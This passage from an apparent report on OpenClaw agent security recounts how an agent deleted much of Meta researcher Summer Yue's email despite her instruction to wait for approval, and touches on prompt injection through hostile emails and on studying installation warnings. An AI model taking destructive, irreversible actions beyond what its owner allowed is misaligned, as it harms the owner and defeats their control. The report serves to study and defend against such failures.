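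Scans do show whether owners install updates. According to SiliconANGLE, only a minority of the exposed agents in SecurityScorecard's data had the latest version, which fixed serious flaws. Updating is among the simplest security measures and much easier than giving up a tool, so owners who don't update probably won't rebuild their setup around a sandbox. But owners who leave a gateway open may be less careful than the rest, so their habits are weak evidence of what other owners do.

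### The alignment director's inbox

OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, gave a much blunter warning than the one in the setup program. "Most non-techies should not install this," he said, according to Enterprise Security Tech. His warning implies that technical people can handle the risk. Summer Yue's accident in February 2026, in which an OpenClaw agent deleted her email, tests that idea.

Fortune (2026) describes Yue as director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research" at Meta. Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend, which means few owners could have known more about how a model can go wrong.

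Yue had also taken precautions by testing the agent on a small inbox and telling it to wait for approval. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had also removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files.

Yue probably took more care than most hobbyists do, but none of her precautions limited what the agent could do to her real mail once her instruction was lost. If the agent had been able to read mail but not delete it, it could still have suggested deletions for Yue to make herself.

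Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman reported that the agent had deleted the entire inbox, while TechBriefly (2026) reports more than 200 emails. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) gives "hundreds", and the AI Incident Database entry *Summer Yue* says only that the agent tried to delete emails. Accounts of Yue's instruction to the agent also differ. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives it as a ban, "Do not delete any emails", whereas TechBriefly quotes her as telling the agent to wait, "don't action until I tell you to."

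One case shows that expertise doesn't always protect an owner, but not how often experts have such accidents. The story spread partly because of Yue's job, and a less well-known owner who lost 200 emails might have gone unnoticed. Knowing about alignment is also different from having practice in setting permissions on a mail account. Yue's attention may well have limited the damage. Akhond and colleagues quote a less fortunate owner, whose agent kept retrying a task for six hours overnight and used about two million tokens.

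No attacker was involved in Yue's case. An attacker who sent a hostile email would have faced the same weak defenses and tried to hide the agent's actions.

### From a warning to a setting

No published study seems to have tracked which settings people chose after seeing a particular warning about prompt injection. Zheng and colleagues came closest by recording participants' settings before and after they received advice. But a tool guided the participants through the repairs, and no comparison group received only a warning.

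Some of the necessary data may already be on owners' computers. OpenClaw's configuration file contains the sandbox and tool settings, and it can also contain the time when someone accepted the installation warning. Researchers could collect these details from volunteers and compare the settings of people who accepted different versions of the warning. The comparison would be rough because the software and its users changed over the same months. Volunteers might also be more careful than other owners.

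To find out which owners had read the warning, the researchers would have to ask a question that only someone who had read it could answer, such as whether an agent can follow instructions in a stranger's email when only its owner is allowed to message it. They could then check whether the owners who answered correctly had restricted their agents more than the others had.
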